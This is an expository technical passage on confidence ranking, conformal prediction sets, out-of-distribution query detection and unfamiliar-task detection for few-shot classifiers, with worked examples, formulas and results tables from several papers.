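The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. It is 0.5 for the first classifier and 1 for the second. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023), a comparison of 523 ImageNet classifiers, uses the AUROC alongside the ECE for this reason.

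Another common summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve. *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023) defines coverage as the share of queries above the threshold and risk as the error rate among them. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) objects that this area gives too much weight to very confident errors. With 100 queries, an error at the top of the ranking adds 0.052 to the area and an error in 50th place adds 0.007. If risk instead counts errors as a share of all queries, as the paper prefers, the two errors add 0.010 and 0.005. (Someone who acts only on the few most confident answers might prefer the original weighting.)

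A few-shot classifier can rank its predictions well by confidence within each task but poorly across tasks if its calibration error varies between tasks. Suppose it reports 0.95 confidence on one task and is right 80% of the time, and reports 0.90 on another and is right 90% of the time. A shared threshold of 0.92 would accept the predictions on the first task and withhold those on the second, even though the second set is more accurate.

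Differences in calibration between classes can also make withholding predictions less effective. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examined 25 clinical conditions and found that worse calibration on the rarer class was associated with smaller gains from rejecting low-confidence predictions, and that rejection sometimes made the remaining predictions worse.

Pandey and Yu provide some few-shot evidence on ranking predictions by confidence. They kept only the most confident predictions on 600 5-way 5-shot tasks, and their evidential classifier was more accurate than VERSA, a Bayesian method, at every cut-off they tried. But a classifier that is more accurate overall can do better in this comparison even if its confidence is no better at separating correct predictions from errors.

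Training a second model to predict the classifier's loss on each query can help show whether the ranking used to decide which predictions to withhold could be improved. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) proves that if no such model predicts the loss much better than the entropy of the classifier's own probabilities does, the ranking is already close to the best possible.

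### Sets of labels with a guaranteed rate

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels that contains the true one at a rate the user chooses, such as 90%, even if the classifier's confidence is wrong.

The method needs $n$ labelled calibration examples that played no part in fitting the classifier. Each gets a nonconformity score, which is high when its true label looks unlikely. One minus the probability of the true class will do. For a rate of $1-\alpha$, the cut-off is the $k$-th smallest score, with

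$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

The set for a new query contains every label whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

This works because, if the query comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. So it is among the $k$ smallest with probability at least $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. Formally, the calibration examples and the query must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint distribution.

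Suppose the classifier gives the true classes of nine held-out images probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.85, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.08. For a rate of 80%, $k$ is 8 and the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.40. For the earlier query with squared distances of 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8, the classifier gives the top two classes probabilities of 0.70 and 0.26, so the set contains only the nearest class. For 90%, the cut-off drops to 0.08 and the set grows to two labels. For 95%, $k$ is 10, but there are only nine scores, so the method must return all five labels.

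$n$ examples can guarantee that an informative prediction set contains the true class at a rate of at most $n/(n+1)$. A 5-way 5-shot task has 25 examples, so a guarantee across all classes can reach 96%. A separate guarantee for each class can reach only 83%, because each class has five examples.

Overconfidence alone doesn't break the guarantee. In a two-class task, doubling all the log-odds changes the scores but not their order, so the sets stay the same. Poor ranking makes the sets larger.

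However, the guarantee holds only on average over all the calibration sets a user might have drawn. With nine examples and a target of 90%, about 23% of calibration sets give a true rate below 85%. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) similarly warn in *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* that a user who asks for 90% may get closer to 85%.

A 90% coverage guarantee for prediction sets applies to all queries together, not separately to those with a single label in their set. Suppose 60% of queries get a single label, and a user accepts those answers and refers the rest. The guarantee allows misses on 10% of all queries, and these could all fall among the accepted answers, in which case one accepted answer in six would be wrong.

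### Borrowing examples from other tasks

Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Conformal Prediction with Auxiliary Tasks*, get past the limit on $n$ by learning the cut-off from other tasks. Their classifier is a prototypical network, and a label's score is the query's distance to its prototype. A second network predicts the cut-off for a task from the scores of its support examples, each held out in turn. They then correct these predictions on $l$ labelled calibration tasks. If $\hat{Q}_i$ is the predicted cut-off for task $i$ and $F_i(q)$ is the share of that task's true labels with scores up to $q$, the correction is the smallest $\lambda$ for which

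$$\frac{1}{l+1}\sum_{i=1}^{l} F_i(\hat{Q}_i + \lambda) \ge 1-\alpha$$

Each $F_i$ is at most 1, so the left side is at most $l/(l+1)$. The same limit applies to the number of tasks instead of the number of examples, so a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 calibration tasks.

Tests of the method used 10-way tasks with 16 examples per class, drawn from miniImageNet images and sentences that describe a relationship between two things. The baseline used the same kind of meta-trained network but set a separate cut-off for each class from the new task's own examples.

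| Data | Target rate | Rate, own examples | Labels per set, own examples | Rate, other tasks | Labels per set, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 95% | 100% | 10.00 | 95% | 3.80 |
| Images | 90% | 94% | 4.22 | 90% | 2.85 |
| Images | 80% | 83% | 2.38 | 80% | 1.89 |
| Sentences | 95% | 100% | 10.00 | 95% | 1.65 |
| Sentences | 90% | 94% | 1.84 | 90% | 1.39 |
| Sentences | 80% | 83% | 1.25 | 80% | 1.12 |

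With sixteen examples, the baseline can guarantee at most 94% coverage, so at a target of 95% it returns all ten labels. At a target of 90%, it delivers 94%. The fairest comparison is probably between 4.22 labels at 94% and 3.80 labels at 95%, which is a much smaller improvement than the drop from 10 to 3.80 suggests. Much of the benefit comes from hitting the target exactly.

The trade-off is a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over tasks. A rate of 90% could mean 100% on half the tasks and 80% on the other half. The guarantee also requires the new task to come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks. In the experiments, the new tasks and the calibration tasks apparently came from the same test pool. Two random 10-way tasks from miniImageNet's 20 test classes share five classes on average, so these results provide little evidence about a new domain.

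*Few-Shot Calibration of Set Predictors via Meta-Learned Cross-Validation-Based Conformal Prediction* (Park, Cohen and Simeone, 2022) presents meta-XB, a method that keeps the guarantee within each task. It holds out one part of the support set at a time, trains a classifier on the rest and scores the held-out examples. For a query, it gives each candidate label the lowest score from any of these classifiers, which makes the prediction set more inclusive. Meta-training chooses starting weights that keep the sets small, but the cut-off depends only on the new task's examples. If the training tasks match the new task poorly, the sets may get larger, but the guarantee still holds.

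The number of rounds affects the limit. With $n$ examples and $J$ rounds, the smallest error rate that the method can guarantee is

$$\alpha_{\min} = \frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{1 - J/n}{J+1}$$

With 25 support images, holding out one at a time allows a guarantee of up to 96%. Holding out five at a time takes a fifth as many rounds but lowers that limit to 83%.

Park, Cohen and Simeone mostly tested at the limit, with nine examples for a 90% target or four for 80%. In one test, the classifier had to tell apart two types of radio signal from nine examples. Ordinary conformal methods returned both labels, which is useless. Fisch's approach and meta-XB both gave smaller sets, but only meta-XB met the target rate on all tasks. The same happened on two-class miniImageNet tasks. On synthetic five-class tasks, meta-XB averaged about three labels after training on 100 tasks, compared with more than four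 without meta-learning. The advantage disappeared with more data, and ordinary methods were preferable from about 80 examples.

The table shows which guarantees survive each kind of mismatch.

| | Task's own examples | Fisch and colleagues | Meta-XB |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate holds | In each task | On average over tasks | In each task |
| New domain, support and queries match | Still holds | Can fail | Still holds |
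| Queries differ from support images | Can fail | Holds if the calibration tasks have the same kind of shift | Can fail |

### Conformal sets for vision-language models

People who use a few images to adapt a vision-language model to a new task may want to calibrate it with the same images. Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, with models for tissue samples, retinal photographs and chest X-rays. Adaptation raised accuracy by an average of 16.9 points over nine datasets. But reusing the images to set the cut-off broke the guarantee, because an adapted classifier fits the images it was adapted on better than new ones.

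The proposed solution is full conformal prediction. It adds the query to the support set under each candidate label in turn, refits the classifier, and keeps the label in the prediction set if the query's score isn't unusual compared with the support scores. Under the true label, the query influences the classifier as much as any support image does, so their scores are comparable. The resulting prediction sets were up to 27% smaller than those from ordinary conformal prediction on the unadapted model, with the same coverage guarantee.

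This takes one refit per label for every query. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues reduce the computation in each refit by adding the image vectors of each class to its text vector instead of running gradient descent. Because 1,000 classes still require a lot of computation, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu first discard unlikely labels with a classifier based only on text. The two stages share the allowed error. For a target of 90%, the text stage may discard the true label 0.5% of the time, which leaves 9.5% for the full method. On ImageNet, the procedure adds about 30 milliseconds per image.

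The text stage has its own $n/(n+1)$ limit. At an error rate of 0.5%, it needs at least 199 labelled images before it can discard anything, so it has no effect with a 25-image support set, but it is hardly needed when there are only five labels to try.

### Queries that belong to none of the classes

In a five-species task, a photograph of a sixth species has no correct label, so a conformal set can't contain the true species. A softmax still divides all the probability among the five species in the task.

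Snell and Zemel tested whether few-shot classifiers can detect queries from outside a task's classes. Each of their 1,000 5-way 5-shot tasks had 75 queries from the task's classes and 75 from five other classes. They used the negative of the largest logit as the outlier score, so a query that matched no class well would score high. They computed the AUROC within each task and averaged the results. OVE, their Gaussian process classifier, generally did best across the datasets.

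Because each task had its own AUROC, the test doesn't show whether one threshold would suit every task. How useful a threshold is also depends on the share of outside queries. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of outside queries and 20% of the others. If half of all queries come from outside, 80% of the flagged ones are outside queries. If only 5% of all queries come from outside, the share among flagged queries falls to 17%.

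Unknown classes that resemble known ones are the hardest to detect. Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, found that classifiers often accept them with high confidence, and that a stronger encoder can make this worse. Their method checks whether there is enough evidence specific to the predicted class to accept the query, rather than applying one threshold to a single score. On birds, aircraft and difficult ImageNet classes, this substantially reduced confident false acceptances while rejecting known queries at the same rate.

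Other methods learn to reject queries during meta-training. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) describes the set-up, in which some training queries come from classes missing from the support set and the model must decide whether to accept each query. *Meta-learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Density Estimation in Latent Space* (2022) fits a mixture of Gaussians to the few labelled examples and trains the feature network to map out-of-distribution queries to regions of low density. Both approaches learn to recognise such queries from the training tasks, so they may work less well in a new domain.

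### Whole tasks unlike the training tasks

*Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning for Multimodal Task Distributions* (Almecija, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced UNLIMITD, a method for detecting unfamiliar tasks before answering any of their queries. *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning* (Park, Almecija and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller account of the method and renames it LUMA.

The method approximates a network as linear in its weights and learns a normal prior over changes to those weights. Given the inputs of a new task's support set, the prior implies a normal distribution for the labels $Y$, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The warning score is the negative log-likelihood of the actual labels:

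$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(Y-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (Y-\mu) + \log\det\Sigma\right] + \text{constant}$$

A high score means the labels would be surprising if the task resembled the training tasks. When the training tasks fall into several families, the method uses a mixture of priors.

The tests used simple curves with five labelled points each. In one version, all training tasks were sine curves, and the unfamiliar tasks were straight lines and quadratics. In the other, training also included straight lines, so only quadratics were unfamiliar. The table gives the AUROC for telling unfamiliar tasks from familiar ones.

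| Method | Trained on sine curves | Trained on sine curves and lines |
|---|---|---|
| UNLIMITD/LUMA | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Conditional neural process | 0.999 | 0.509 |
| PLATIPUS | 0.820 | 0.668 |
| Bayesian MAML | 0.671 | 0.528 |
| DKT | 0.253 | 0.195 |

The conditional neural process, which compresses the support set into a single vector, did almost perfectly with one family of training tasks and no better than chance with two. DKT's scores were below 0.5, so it tended to rate the unfamiliar tasks as more familiar than the known ones.

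These are regression tasks, where the labels are numbers. The method assumes that the labels are normally distributed, and extending it to classification is left to future work. For now, the closest equivalents for a classifier are the checks described earlier, which measure within-class spread and the density of the support features under MetaQDA's prior.

A warning about a task doesn't justify refusing every query in it. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* points out that abstaining on all unfamiliar inputs would be too cautious, because models answer many of them correctly. It is better to have a person check a random sample of the answers above the threshold. If 10% of those answers were wrong, a sample of 29 would have less than a 5% chance of containing no errors, so an error-free sample of that size is decent evidence that the threshold works on this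 task. The queries already referred to a person can't replace this sample, because they all fell below the threshold.
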